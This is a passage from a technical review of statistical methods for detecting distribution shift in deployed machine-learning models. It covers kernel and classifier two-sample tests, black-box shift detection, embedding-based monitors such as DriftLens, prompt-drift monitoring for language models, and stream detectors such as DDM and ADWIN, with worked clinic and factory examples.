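The kernel determines which differences the MMD can detect. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has many more extreme values. With the common Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. But the test's power on a limited sample depends on the scale σ. If σ is very small, hardly any two inputs count as similar, and if it is very large, nearly all of them do. Testers often set σ to the median distance between the inputs.

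A kernel with a single scale may not suit the whole data set. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) train a neural network to produce a kernel that can treat different regions of the data differently, and they train it to maximize the test's power. MMD also takes a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of samples.

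### A classifier that tells old data from new

Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish the two samples. Lopez-Paz and Oquab label the reference inputs 0 and the new inputs 1, shuffle them, train a classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, the classifier can do no better than chance, so its accuracy on n held-out inputs will be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n).

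If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the power of the test is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for α = 0.05. A classifier that is right 55% of the time would detect the change with a probability of about 26% if n is 100 and 94% if n is 1,000.

Small batches are a problem because inputs used for training can't also be used for testing. A flexible classifier can find subtler differences, but it needs more training data, which leaves less for the test. A simple classifier may miss the change. For example, logistic regression on the clinic's two symptoms adds up a weight for each symptom, so it would not detect the change in how they combine.

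The result is easier to interpret than those of the other tests. The classifier's accuracy shows how distinguishable the samples are, and the inputs it most confidently labels as new give an idea of what has changed.

### Testing the model's predictions

The fourth test uses the deployed model. A tumour classifier reduces an image with thousands of pixels to one predicted label, so comparing the frequencies of predicted labels is much easier than comparing images. Lipton and colleagues showed under what conditions this comparison can reveal a change in the true labels before anyone has observed those labels.

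They assume label shift, meaning that P(X|Y) stays the same. A fixed classifier then makes each prediction ŷ for a given true class y as often as before, so

P_new(ŷ) = Σ_y P_old(ŷ|y) · P_new(y)

P_old(ŷ|y) comes from the reference data and P_new(ŷ) from the new predictions, so only the new class frequencies, P_new(y), are unknown. The equations have a unique solution if the confusion matrix, the table of how often each true class receives each prediction, is invertible. The matrix would not be invertible if the classifier predicted disease equally often for ill and healthy patients. Every class in the new data must also occur in the reference data. Under these conditions, the true class frequencies have changed if and only if the predicted ones have.

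The clinic's classifier predicts disease for 60% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If it starts to predict disease for 35% of all patients, then under the label-shift assumption the share π of ill patients satisfies 0.6π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.35, so π is 0.5. This estimate is correct for the outbreak in the first section. The change in referrals would produce the same 35% rate, but only 27.5% of patients would be ill. The alarm would still be correct, but the 50% estimate would be far too high because the label-shift assumption fails.

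The method is called black-box shift estimation when it estimates the new label frequencies, and black-box shift detection when it only tests for a change. The detector can also react to other kinds of shift, but Lipton and colleagues note that the distribution of inputs may have changed even if the distribution of predictions hasn't. The clinic's classifier ignores fever, so the change in how rash and fever combine wouldn't affect its predictions.

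In one experiment, Lipton and colleagues removed some of the fives from a set of handwritten digits. When they removed half, a KS test on a classifier's outputs had more power than a kernel test on the images, and nearly as much as a test that used the true labels. Training the classifier further increased the KS test's power.

### *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared combinations of tests and ways of simplifying the data. They used two sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photos of CIFAR-10, and altered the test images in several ways:

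- adding random noise
- rotating, shifting and zooming
- making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier
- removing images of one class
- combining changes to the images with changes in the class frequencies

Rabanser and colleagues applied most changes at several strengths and to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They tested batches of 10 to 10,000 images at a significance level of 0.05 and repeated each test on five random splits of the data. They ran MMD only on batches of up to 1,000 images because of the computation it requires.

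An MNIST image consists of 784 numbers and a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072. They tested these numbers directly and also reduced each image to 32 numbers using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which images vary most, random projections, or autoencoders, networks in which one part compresses an image and another reconstructs it. They also ran tests on an image classifier's ten softmax probabilities or on its predicted label alone. The table shows the share of tests that detected the shift, averaged over all simulated shifts.

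| What was tested | Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Softmax probabilities | KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted label | Chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Old-or-new classifier | Binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
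| Softmax probabilities | MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | – |

KS tests on the softmax probabilities, with a Bonferroni correction, did best overall. One likely reason is that testing ten probabilities requires a much milder correction than testing 784 or 3,072 pixel values. The probabilities also contain more information than the predicted label, since noise can lower a classifier's confidence without changing the label. The old-or-new classifier did badly with up to 100 images, as expected for a method that needs training data, but caught up with larger samples.

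The averages hide large differences between shifts. With 100 images, the winning combination detected 93% of shifts that combined moderate changes to the images with the removal of one class, but only 7% of those that just removed images of one class. Even with 10,000 images, it missed 30% of the latter. A test designed for many kinds of change is less sensitive to each one than a test designed for that change alone. For example, 100 digits without a zero are strong evidence of a shift to someone counting zeros. But removing all the zeros opens a gap of only about 0.1 in one softmax probability, and with ten features and 100 images, the KS test needs a gap of about 0.17 to detect a shift.

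Some of the detected shifts were harmless. In COIL-100, a set of photos of objects taken from all sides, Rabanser and colleagues used photos from half of the viewing angles as reference data and the rest as new data. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not drop. The team also found a shift between MNIST's original training and test images, which researchers had generally treated as coming from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. A person would hardly notice the difference, but a KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

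### What later comparisons changed

*Failing Loudly* used small images and relatively few classes. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2023) ran a similar comparison on ImageNet and proposed a new method, coverage-based detection. The method uses reference data to set ten confidence thresholds and work out how many normal inputs should exceed each one. It raises an alarm if too few inputs in a new window do so. The table shows the AUROC for telling shifted from normal windows with a ResNet-50.

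| Method | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on softmax probabilities | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| MMD on embeddings | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Average maximum softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Coverage-based detection | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The earlier winner was still second best overall, but the new method was clearly better on small windows. The third row shows that averaging a single-input score over a window is a poor substitute for a test designed for batches. Coverage-based detection is also much faster. With a million reference images, it took about 0.0005 seconds per window, compared with 97 seconds for the KS test. Sorting the reference data beforehand would save much of the KS test's time. The version of coverage-based detection tested responds only to a fall in confidence, so it would miss a shift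 towards inputs that are easier for the classifier.

On tabular data, the ranking of the tests depends heavily on the details. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) gradually raised people's ages by up to 20 years in a data set with 14 features. The KS test flagged up to 90% of the days with drift and a classifier test up to 46%, while MMD with a default kernel detected almost nothing. This is a small study of one data set, but the result is plausible because the kernel measures distance over all 14 features together, so the test can miss a change in one of them.

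Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, found the opposite. They first reproduced detection rates from *Failing Loudly* to within 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They then added artificial drift to a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. A fast approximation of MMD detected 80.4% of the stronger drifts with a false alarm rate of 3.2%. The KS test raised an alarm every time, whether or not there was drift.

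The KS test failed because some columns work like identification numbers. The reference and new samples were drawn from the table in different ways, so these numbers differed between the samples even without drift. The failure therefore reflects the choice of columns and samples more than a general weakness of the KS test. When the artificial drift changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels, even MMD was unreliable.

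Some systems combine tests. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a KS test on a classifier's scores and MMD on its embeddings, because the embeddings can change while the distribution of scores stays the same.

### A small shift in a large sample

Suppose the share of the clinic's patients with a rash rises from 20% to 22%, and P(Y|X) stays the same. The classifier's accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.22 × 0.6 + 0.78 × 0.9 = 0.834, or about one extra error per 170 patients. With n patients in each sample, a standard test for comparing two shares uses the statistic

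z = (0.22 − 0.20) / √(0.21 × 0.79 × 2/n)

where 0.21 is the average of the two shares. At a significance level of 0.05, the clinic raises an alarm if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The table shows z and the p-value if the samples match the true shares exactly, and the chance of an alarm when they vary at random.

| Patients per sample | z | p-value | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 6% |
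| 1,000 | 1.10 | 0.27 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 3.47 | 0.0005 | 93% |

An alarm is hardly more likely with 100 patients than if nothing had changed, but it is almost certain with 10,000, although the change and the loss of accuracy are the same. If half the patients in the new sample came from before the change, the difference between the samples would halve, and the clinic would need four times as many patients for the same z.

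A much more harmful shift can have a larger p-value. If the share of patients with a rash rises to 50%, accuracy falls by nine percentage points. With 20 patients per sample, 4 in the old sample and 10 in the new one would typically have a rash, which gives a z of 1.99 and a p-value of about 0.05. That is a hundred times the p-value for the 0.6-point loss in the large sample. Statistical significance measures the strength of the evidence that something has changed, not how much the change matters or whether it is an improvement.

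An estimate of the size of the change is more useful. With 10,000 patients per sample, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in the share with a rash is about 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. Each additional point lowers the classifier's accuracy by 0.3 points, so the loss is probably between 0.3 and 0.9 points. This calculation is valid only if P(Y|X) has not changed, which the clinic can't check without new diagnoses.

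Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose testing for a change in the data and for a loss of performance separately. The null hypothesis of the second test is that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerated amount τ:

M_old − M_new ≤ τ

where M is a measure such as accuracy. If the clinic tolerated a loss of two percentage points, a loss of 0.6 points would rarely set off this alarm, however many patients it tested. But measuring M_new requires the true diagnoses of at least some new patients, which are often late, expensive or unavailable.

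## Detecting drift in learned representations

When true labels arrive late or never, a monitor can use only the inputs and what the model computes from them. Raw pixels are hard to compare, and softmax probabilities reduce each input to one number per class. Embeddings, a network's internal activations, are usually much smaller than the input but contain more information than the prediction.

### Why monitors compare embeddings

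A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly all of them, although the photo still shows the same thing. Texts are harder still to compare because their lengths differ and two sentences can mean the same without sharing a word. A typical vision transformer or text classifier turns its input into an embedding of 768 numbers, and similar inputs tend to get similar embeddings. The same statistical method can then monitor photos, texts and sound recordings. The deployed model has to compute the embeddings anyway, so using them takes almost no extra computation.

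### How DriftLens works

Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time*, introduced DriftLens, which monitors the embeddings of a deployed classifier. By "concept drift" they mean any change in the joint distribution. The method has five steps, of which the first four take place before deployment:

1. Run the training data through the classifier and record each item's embedding and predicted label.
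2. Shorten the embeddings with principal component analysis, usually to 150 numbers for the whole batch and 75 for each predicted label.
3. Fit a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the whole batch, and another to the items with each predicted label. A mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ describe each Gaussian completely.
4. Draw 10,000 windows at random from held-out test data and measure how far each lies from the reference Gaussians. Discard the largest 1% of the distances and use the largest remaining one as the threshold. Each predicted label gets its own threshold in the same way.
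5. After deployment, divide the incoming data into windows of the same size, process them like the reference data, and raise an alarm if the distance exceeds the threshold.

The second step is necessary because a usable covariance matrix for 768-dimensional embeddings requires at least 768 of them, but a window of 1,000 items spread evenly over three labels has only about 333 per label.

After the fourth step, the monitor no longer needs the reference data, only their means and covariances. Using a laptop and 500,000 reference items, Greco and colleagues could check a window of data in at most 0.2 seconds.

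The Gaussians for each label help explain an alarm. In one test, a classifier was trained to recognise occupations from short biographies in which all the nurses were women and everyone else was a man. When it was then given biographies of male nurses and of women in the other occupations, the embeddings labelled "nurse" moved the most. Greco and colleagues grouped these biographies into clusters and looked at the most typical ones in each. Several clusters consisted mainly of female professors, journalists, photographers and lawyers, which showed that the classifier was labelling women as nurses.

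### The Fréchet distance

DriftLens measures the distance between the reference Gaussian (b, for baseline) and the window's Gaussian (w) with the Fréchet distance:

FDD(b, w) = ‖μ_b − μ_w‖² + Tr(Σ_b + Σ_w − 2(Σ_b Σ_w)^½)

Tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the embedding is a single number with standard deviation σ, the second term becomes σ_b² + σ_w² − 2σ_bσ_w, and the formula reduces to

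FDD = (μ_b − μ_w)² + (σ_b − σ_w)²

Suppose normal embeddings have a mean of 0, those of a new class have a mean of 6, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If 5% of a window belongs to the new class, the window's mean is 0.3 and its standard deviation is about 1.65. The distance from the normal data, calculated by adding the squared differences in mean and standard deviation, is then 0.3² + 0.65² = 0.51, mostly because of the wider spread. In a clean window of 1,000 items, chance would typically produce a distance of only about 0.0015. A few items from a new class are therefore easy to detect if their embeddings lie far from the normal ones.

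With more than one component, the distance also reflects changes in how the components vary together, which Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) tests on each component miss. If two independent components, each with a standard deviation of 1, develop a correlation of 0.8, the distance is 0.42.

*Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)* (2026) applies the formula to numerical features from the event logs of connected devices rather than to embeddings.

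### The 17 use cases

Greco and colleagues tested DriftLens on 17 combinations of a dataset, a network and a kind of drift. In 12, they left a class out of the training data and introduced it later. In another, they introduced unfamiliar topics within a known class. In three, they added people from groups missing from the training data, and in the last, they blurred the images.

One evaluation of drift detectors mixed drifted items into windows of clean, previously unseen data and counted how many windows each detector flagged. The final score is the harmonic mean of the share of clean windows the detector did not flag and the share of drifted windows it flagged, averaged over windows with 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% drift. A detector that flags every window scores 0 because its share of unflagged clean windows is 0.

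By this score, DriftLens beat four two-sample tests, including KS and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), in 15 of the 17 use cases. MMD did best in the other two, which both used STL-10, a small set of photos of animals and vehicles. In one, the photos were blurred. In the other, trucks were the new class and the classifier was VGG16, an older type of network.

The table shows the share of 1,000-item windows that three of the methods flagged. The news classifier was trained on three topics, and the drifted items were articles on a fourth, science and technology. The other two classifiers predicted a person's gender. The drifted items were East and Southeast Asian faces for one, and voices with Australian, Canadian and Scottish accents for the other.

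| Data | Method | Clean | 5% drifted | 10% drifted | 20% drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (AG News) | DriftLens | 0% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| News (AG News) | MMD | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| News (AG News) | KS | 1% | 3% | 95% | 100% |
| Faces (FairFace) | DriftLens | 0% | 4% | 19% | 95% |
| Faces (FairFace) | MMD | 85% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Faces (FairFace) | KS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
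| Voices (Common Voice) | DriftLens | 7% | 19% | 38% | 85% |
| Voices (Common Voice) | MMD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Voices (Common Voice) | KS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the news articles, DriftLens almost always detected drift when 50 of the 1,000 items in a window (5%) were foreign. The KS test detected it only 3% of the time. With 1,000 items and a Bonferroni correction for 768 components, the test needs the share of items below some value to change by about 7 percentage points, but 5% drift can change that share by at most 5 points, apart from chance. At 10% drift, the change can be large enough, and the detection rate rises to 95%.

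DriftLens performed much worse on the faces. At 5% drift, it flagged barely more windows than it did with no drift. The new faces belonged to the same two classes as the old ones, and training a network to predict gender does little to make it represent ethnicity separately. When the windows were enlarged to 2,000 faces, DriftLens detected 10% drift in 48% of them, up from 19%.

### Was the comparison fair?

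DriftLens's win in 15 use cases depends partly on how often the rival tests raised false alarms. On face and voice data, they flagged most or all of the windows without drift in the table, so their scores were close to zero. In the paper's main comparison with large windows, which covers five use cases, DriftLens averaged 0.82 and the best rival 0.57. Without the face and voice data, the averages are 0.96 and 0.86, which narrows DriftLens's lead from 0.25 to 0.10.

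The choice of reference data may explain many of these false alarms, though Greco and colleagues didn't test this. The rival tests compared each window with embeddings of the classifier's training data. Because the network was fitted to those items, it may embed them differently from unseen items, even if both come from the same distribution. A two-sample test with enough data will detect such a difference and raise an alarm that is statistically correct but useless to an operator.

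DriftLens also uses training data as its reference, but it sets its threshold on held-out data. Suppose one component of the embedding has a standard deviation of 1 for training items and 1.2 for unseen ones. Every clean window, including the held-out ones, then lies about 0.04 from the reference, so the threshold ends up slightly above 0.04 and clean windows don't exceed it.

The results for faces fit this explanation. MMD flagged 25% of clean windows with 500 faces, 85% with 1,000 and 99% with 2,000. A small but real difference between the windows and MMD's reference sample would be detected more often as the windows grew, whereas chance alone would keep the rate near 5% at every size. The mix of classes is unlikely to be the cause, because both the windows and the reference sample were balanced by class.

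*Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that measures the Mahalanobis distance from each recording's embedding to one reference for genuine speech and another for fake speech, and sends unfamiliar recordings to a person for review. The embeddings of genuine recordings sometimes moved away from the training reference, which raised the alert rate even when the recordings came from a familiar setting.

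However, thresholds set on held-out data do not always prevent false alarms. Greco and colleagues replaced the Fréchet distance with four other distances and tested them on posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. With windows of 1,000 posts, all four versions flagged every clean window, even with held-out thresholds. Greco and colleagues suspect that very uneven class sizes in the reference data caused this. A direct test of the inference would give every method the same held-out embeddings as its reference.

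DriftLens's threshold should let about 1% of clean windows trigger an alarm, but DriftLens flagged 7% of clean windows in the voice data and 16% in 20 Newsgroups. One possible reason is that the 10,000 newsgroup windows all came from the same 3,387 test posts, so each post appeared about 3,000 times. Such windows show how much samples from one test set vary, but not how that set differs from later data.

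The amount of reference data also affects the false alarm rate. On STL-10, with trucks as the new class and a vision transformer as the classifier, DriftLens had a false alarm rate of 3% when it used all 5,850 training photos as its reference and 42% when it used a fifth of them.

The comparison may also have made MMD look less sensitive than it is. At a significance level of 0.05, a test may flag 5% of clean windows, but MMD flagged none of the news windows. With a less strict threshold, it might have detected more of the windows with 5% drift. A fairer comparison would set every method to the same false alarm rate and then measure how much drift each detects.

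### What the embeddings leave out

A network that discards a feature cannot reveal a shift in it. Suppose a classifier checks metal parts for defects. All the parts in its training data were steel, and a part was defective if its edge was chipped. The network therefore learned to measure the damage to the edge and ignore the colour:

embedding = 1 × edge damage + 0 × colour

A supplier then starts to deliver copper parts, which are too soft to use. Their edges look like those of the steel parts, so the embeddings have exactly the same distribution as before. The Fréchet distance is zero, and no other test on these embeddings could detect the change, however large the window. The classifier now passes defective parts, even though the new colour is obvious in the photos.

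A network can also retain a feature only weakly. If the weight on colour were 0.1, a change of 1 in colour would move the embedding by 0.1 and add only 0.01 to the Fréchet distance. That might be too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Principal component analysis can hide drift that the network's representation preserves, because it may drop the direction in which the drift occurs. If two components have standard deviations of 3 and 0.1 and the monitor keeps only the first, it misses a shift of 1 in the second, even though that shift is ten standard deviations. Greco and colleagues varied the number of components from 50 to 250 in two use cases, and the results hardly changed. But both cases involved a new class, which may be easier to detect than a subtle change in a minor feature.

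The choice of network can matter more than the choice of test. On STL-10, with trucks as the new class and 10% drift in windows of 250 photos, DriftLens detected every drifted window with a vision transformer's embeddings but only 5% with VGG16's. VGG16 was also the worse classifier, and its embeddings had 4,608 numbers instead of 768, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap in detection. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (2026), which looks for the individual images affected by drift, leaves the role of the embedding to future work.

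*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) compared several encoders, the parts of networks that produce embeddings. On chest X-rays, the diagnostic model's own encoder was relatively poor at detecting a change in the proportions of men and women. Self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels, could detect such subtle shifts because their training is less likely to discard features that don't help with the diagnosis.

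Predictions contain even less information than embeddings. In batches of 250 exams from EMBED, a collection of breast images, a detector that monitored the model's outputs found only 25% of the shifts in how the images were acquired. Detectors that monitored embeddings found at least 80%, except when the encoder had random weights.

Discarding information can also be useful. *Task-Sensitive Concept Drift Detector with Constraint Embedding* (2021) trains the embedding together with the classifier so that, ideally, only drift that affects the classification shows up. This could prevent alarms about background changes that don't affect the labels. But what matters to the task can change after training, as it did in the factory, where colour became relevant only when the copper parts arrived.

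Bar-Shalom and colleagues reduce each input further, to a single number, the classifier's confidence. Their coverage-based detection, described earlier, measures the share of inputs in a window whose confidence exceeds each of ten thresholds. It compares each share with a lower bound on the share expected without drift, which allows for the limited size of the reference sample. If 80% of 10,000 reference images exceed a threshold, the bound is about 79%. If 70% of the images in a new window exceed it, the shortfall is 9 percentage points. The method averages the shortfalls over the ten thresholds and tests whether the average is greater than zero.

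Confidence contains far less information than an embedding but also less irrelevant variation, which may be why this method beat MMD on embeddings in their ImageNet tests. Unlike Greco and colleagues, they fitted the detectors to a sample that the classifier had not been trained on, which avoids the suspected problem with training embeddings. However, the method misses a new kind of image if the classifier is as confident about it as about the old ones.

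### Limits of the method and its tests

Greco and colleagues state that without labels, a monitor can detect only changes in P(X). DriftLens would therefore miss a change like the clinic's new diagnostic criteria, which altered the correct labels but not the patients. When the inputs change, the distance doesn't show whether the classifier makes more errors. No monitor can determine that from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

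Because the Fréchet distance assumes Gaussian embeddings, it can miss other changes. Suppose half of the reference embeddings equal −1 and half equal 1, one value for each class, so their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. If the new embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the Fréchet distance for the whole batch is zero, even though many items now lie between the classes, where the classifier is likely to make mistakes.

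Fitting a separate Gaussian to the items with each predicted label helps here. Items assigned to the upper class used to have a mean of 1 and no spread, but now have a mean of about 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.6, which gives a distance of 0.40. The same problem can still occur within a single class, for example if two distinct types of news article merge into a continuum.

Smaller windows fill faster but make drift harder to detect, as with the clinic's error counts. DriftLens detected 20% drift in 64% of windows of 500 faces and in 95% of windows of 1,000 faces.

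The windows in these experiments also contained nearly equal numbers of items from each known class. Real class frequencies vary, for example when sports news increases during the Olympics. Such a change moves the mean of the whole batch and could trigger an alarm even if the classifier handles every article as well as before. Greco and colleagues list unbalanced data as future work.

### Monitoring text and language models

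The input to a large language model is harder to define, because a single prompt can combine instructions, background and a list of possible answers. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) monitors language models that choose among given options. It embeds each case by averaging the model's final-layer activations over the description of the situation, leaving out the options so that a new set of them doesn't look like drift. The drift score is the distance from this embedding to the nearest ones in a reference pool, so the method doesn't assume that embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution.

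*SHIFT-JEV* sets its alarm levels by simulation so that at most 5% of data streams without a shift produce a false alarm. For long streams, this is stricter than DriftLens's target of false alarms on 1% of clean windows. If those alarms are independent, 63% of streams with 100 clean windows will have at least one.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied how much real prompts change and whether the change affects performance. They compared prompts from different periods, user groups and places in WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. One of their measures, MAUVE, divides the embedding space into regions and compares how often prompts from two sets fall into each. A score near 1 means the sets are very similar, and two random samples of WildChat prompts averaged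 0.96.

To measure the effect on performance, they fine-tuned one model on prompts like those in the test and another on old or otherwise different prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then judged which model gave better answers. The table shows the averages over three base models.

| Difference between prompts | MAUVE | Comparisons lost by the model trained on different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% |
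| User group | 0.61 | 87% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% |

Prompts from different user groups were the most similar by MAUVE, yet the model trained on the wrong group lost about twice as often as a model trained on older prompts. An alarm threshold based on MAUVE alone would therefore rank these shifts misleadingly. The comparison is not quite even, because in the tests over time the second model trained on prompts from all periods up to the test, including those available to the first, so the two models had more in common. Within these tests, longer time gaps were associated with larger shifts and more losses.

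Some operators can't store or inspect user data. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard et al., 2026) describes ProxyDrift, which Microsoft uses in a productivity suite with hundreds of millions of users. ProxyDrift reduces each interaction to 21 categorical properties, such as the user's intent, the tone and the desired output format. A language model inside the protected system assigns most of these properties, and only the properties leave the system.

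ProxyDrift compares how common each category is in live use and in the set of examples that Microsoft uses to evaluate the application. For each property, it computes a distance d between the two sets of frequencies and compares it with the average distance after randomly shuffling the evaluation set's frequencies:

alignment = max(0, 1 − d / average shuffled distance)

If d is 0.1 and the shuffled average is 0.5, the alignment is 0.8. A combined score gives more weight to properties that experts consider important, such as intent, and less to properties that largely repeat one another.

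Categories are easier to interpret than embeddings. An engineer can see from the categories that users now ask for more presentations, but can't tell from a larger Fréchet distance what has changed. However, ProxyDrift can detect only changes captured by the categories that people designed in advance.

Bruin (2025), in *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning*, tested whether embeddings give early warning of falling performance, using eight years of Amazon reviews and a recommendation model. Distances between embedding vectors, such as the Euclidean distance, gave a signal an average of 87 days before performance dropped. Distances between whole distributions, such as MMD, often gave a signal later but produced fewer false alarms. The 87-day average is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, because a detector that raises frequent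 alarms will usually have raised one in the three months before any given drop.

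## Monitoring a stream over time: error rates and false alarms

When correct labels arrive soon after the predictions, a monitor can count the model's errors directly instead of checking the model's embeddings for signs of a problem. But a monitor that runs for months makes thousands of comparisons, and each one can produce a false alarm.

### The Drift Detection Method

In 2004, Gama, Medas and colleagues proposed the Drift Detection Method (DDM) in *Learning with Drift Detection*. DDM updates the model's error rate after every case. If the error rate over the first i cases is p_i, its standard deviation is

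s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i)

While nothing changes, s_i shrinks as cases accumulate, so p_i + s_i should fall or level off. DDM records the values of p and s at the point where their sum was lowest, p_min and s_min, and has two alarm levels:

Warning: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 s_min

Drift: p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 s_min

After a warning, DDM stores the incoming cases. If the error rate reaches the drift level, a new model learns from the stored cases alone. If the error rate drops back below the warning level first, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

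Suppose the clinic from the first section learns each patient's true diagnosis immediately. Its classifier misclassifies 16% of the first 1,000 patients, then 22% after the diagnostic criteria change. If the errors among the first 1,000 are evenly spread, the warning level is 0.160 + 2 × 0.0116 = 0.183 and the drift level is 0.195.

| Patients so far | Errors so far | p | s | p + s | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
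| 1,000 | 160 | 0.160 | 0.0116 | 0.172 | Lowest value so far |
| 1,200 | 204 | 0.170 | 0.0108 | 0.181 | Normal |
| 1,300 | 226 | 0.174 | 0.0105 | 0.184 | Warning |
| 1,600 | 292 | 0.183 | 0.0097 | 0.192 | Warning |
| 1,750 | 325 | 0.186 | 0.0093 | 0.195 | Drift |

The warning comes about 265 patients after the change and the drift alarm about 740 after it. If the clinic had seen 10,000 patients before the change, the drift alarm would have taken about 1,430, because p averages over the whole history and a long stable period dilutes the new errors. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) describes a variant called RDDM that periodically discards old cases for this reason. Another variant, EDDM, tracks the distance between successive errors. According to Khan and Sadaoui, it suits gradual changes better than DDM does but is sensitive to noise.

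DDM can also raise a false alarm if the classifier happens to make few errors at the start. If it makes only 2 errors on the first 40 patients, p_min is 0.05, s_min is 0.034 and the drift level is 0.153. DDM then declares a drift once the observed error rate rises to its true value of 16%. The chance of 2 or fewer errors in the first 40 cases is about 3.5%.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM mainly by its effect on the final model. On one artificial dataset, a neural network ended with an error rate of 35.1% without DDM and 0.2% with it. A perceptron, a simple linear model, gained little or nothing on most datasets. A decision tree trained on all past data had an error rate of 18.7% when predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall over one day. Training it only on the cases DDM selected reduced this to 10.4%, matching the best result from an exhaustive search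 over 134 training periods. These results show that DDM can pick useful training data, but nobody knew when the electricity market had drifted, so they don't show whether its alarms were correct.

### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed ADWIN (adaptive windowing) so that users don't have to guess how fast the data will change. It averages over a window of recent results, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, rather than over the whole history. The window grows while the results look stable. After each new case, ADWIN tests the ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a bound ε, it drops the older part.

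For n_0 older cases and n_1 newer ones, the bound is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where n = n_0 + n_1 and 1/m = 1/n_0 + 1/n_1

The user sets δ, which limits the chance of a false cut at each step. (Bayram and colleagues give the rule with 2ε, but the original test uses ε.) The bound ε shrinks as both parts of the window grow, so ADWIN can detect a large change from a few cases but needs many to detect a small one.

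With δ = 0.002 and 1,000 patients before the change, ADWIN cuts its window about 146 patients after a jump in the clinic's error rate from 16% to 40%. For the rise from 16% to 22%, it would need about 4,650 patients on each side of the change. If it had only 1,000 from before, no number of later patients would be enough. The bound is this conservative because it holds for any results between 0 and 1, however variable. Common software versions use a tighter bound that accounts for the observed variance, so they react sooner.

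Another version, ADWIN2, saves time and memory by storing summaries of the window. Either version can monitor any bounded number, including a model's confidence. When it monitors confidence, a cut in the window shows only that the confidence has changed.

### When labels arrive late or not at all

Neither DDM nor ADWIN can react to an error before someone discovers it. Suppose the clinic sees 50 patients a day and confirms each diagnosis after 30 days. To raise an alarm, DDM needs confirmed diagnoses for about 740 patients seen after the change. The clinic takes 15 days to see that many patients and another 30 to confirm the last diagnoses. In those 45 days, the classifier assesses about 2,250 patients to whom the new criteria apply. If the clinic confirms the diagnosis of only one patient in ten, chosen at random, the alarm comes after almost six months.

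Missing labels are a greater problem if the model's predictions determine which cases get labels. Suppose the clinic sends only patients with a rash for a confirmatory test. If the disease then becomes three times as common among patients without a rash, the classifier misses all the additional cases. The error rate among tested patients stays at 40%, however, so DDM and ADWIN would have no change to detect.

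Some operators replace missing labels with cheaper substitutes, such as the judgement of another model. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to software for monitoring AI systems, describes a way to correct these substitutes with a few real labels. For each batch, it estimates the error rate as

error among labelled cases + λ × (substitute error among unlabelled cases − substitute error among labelled cases)

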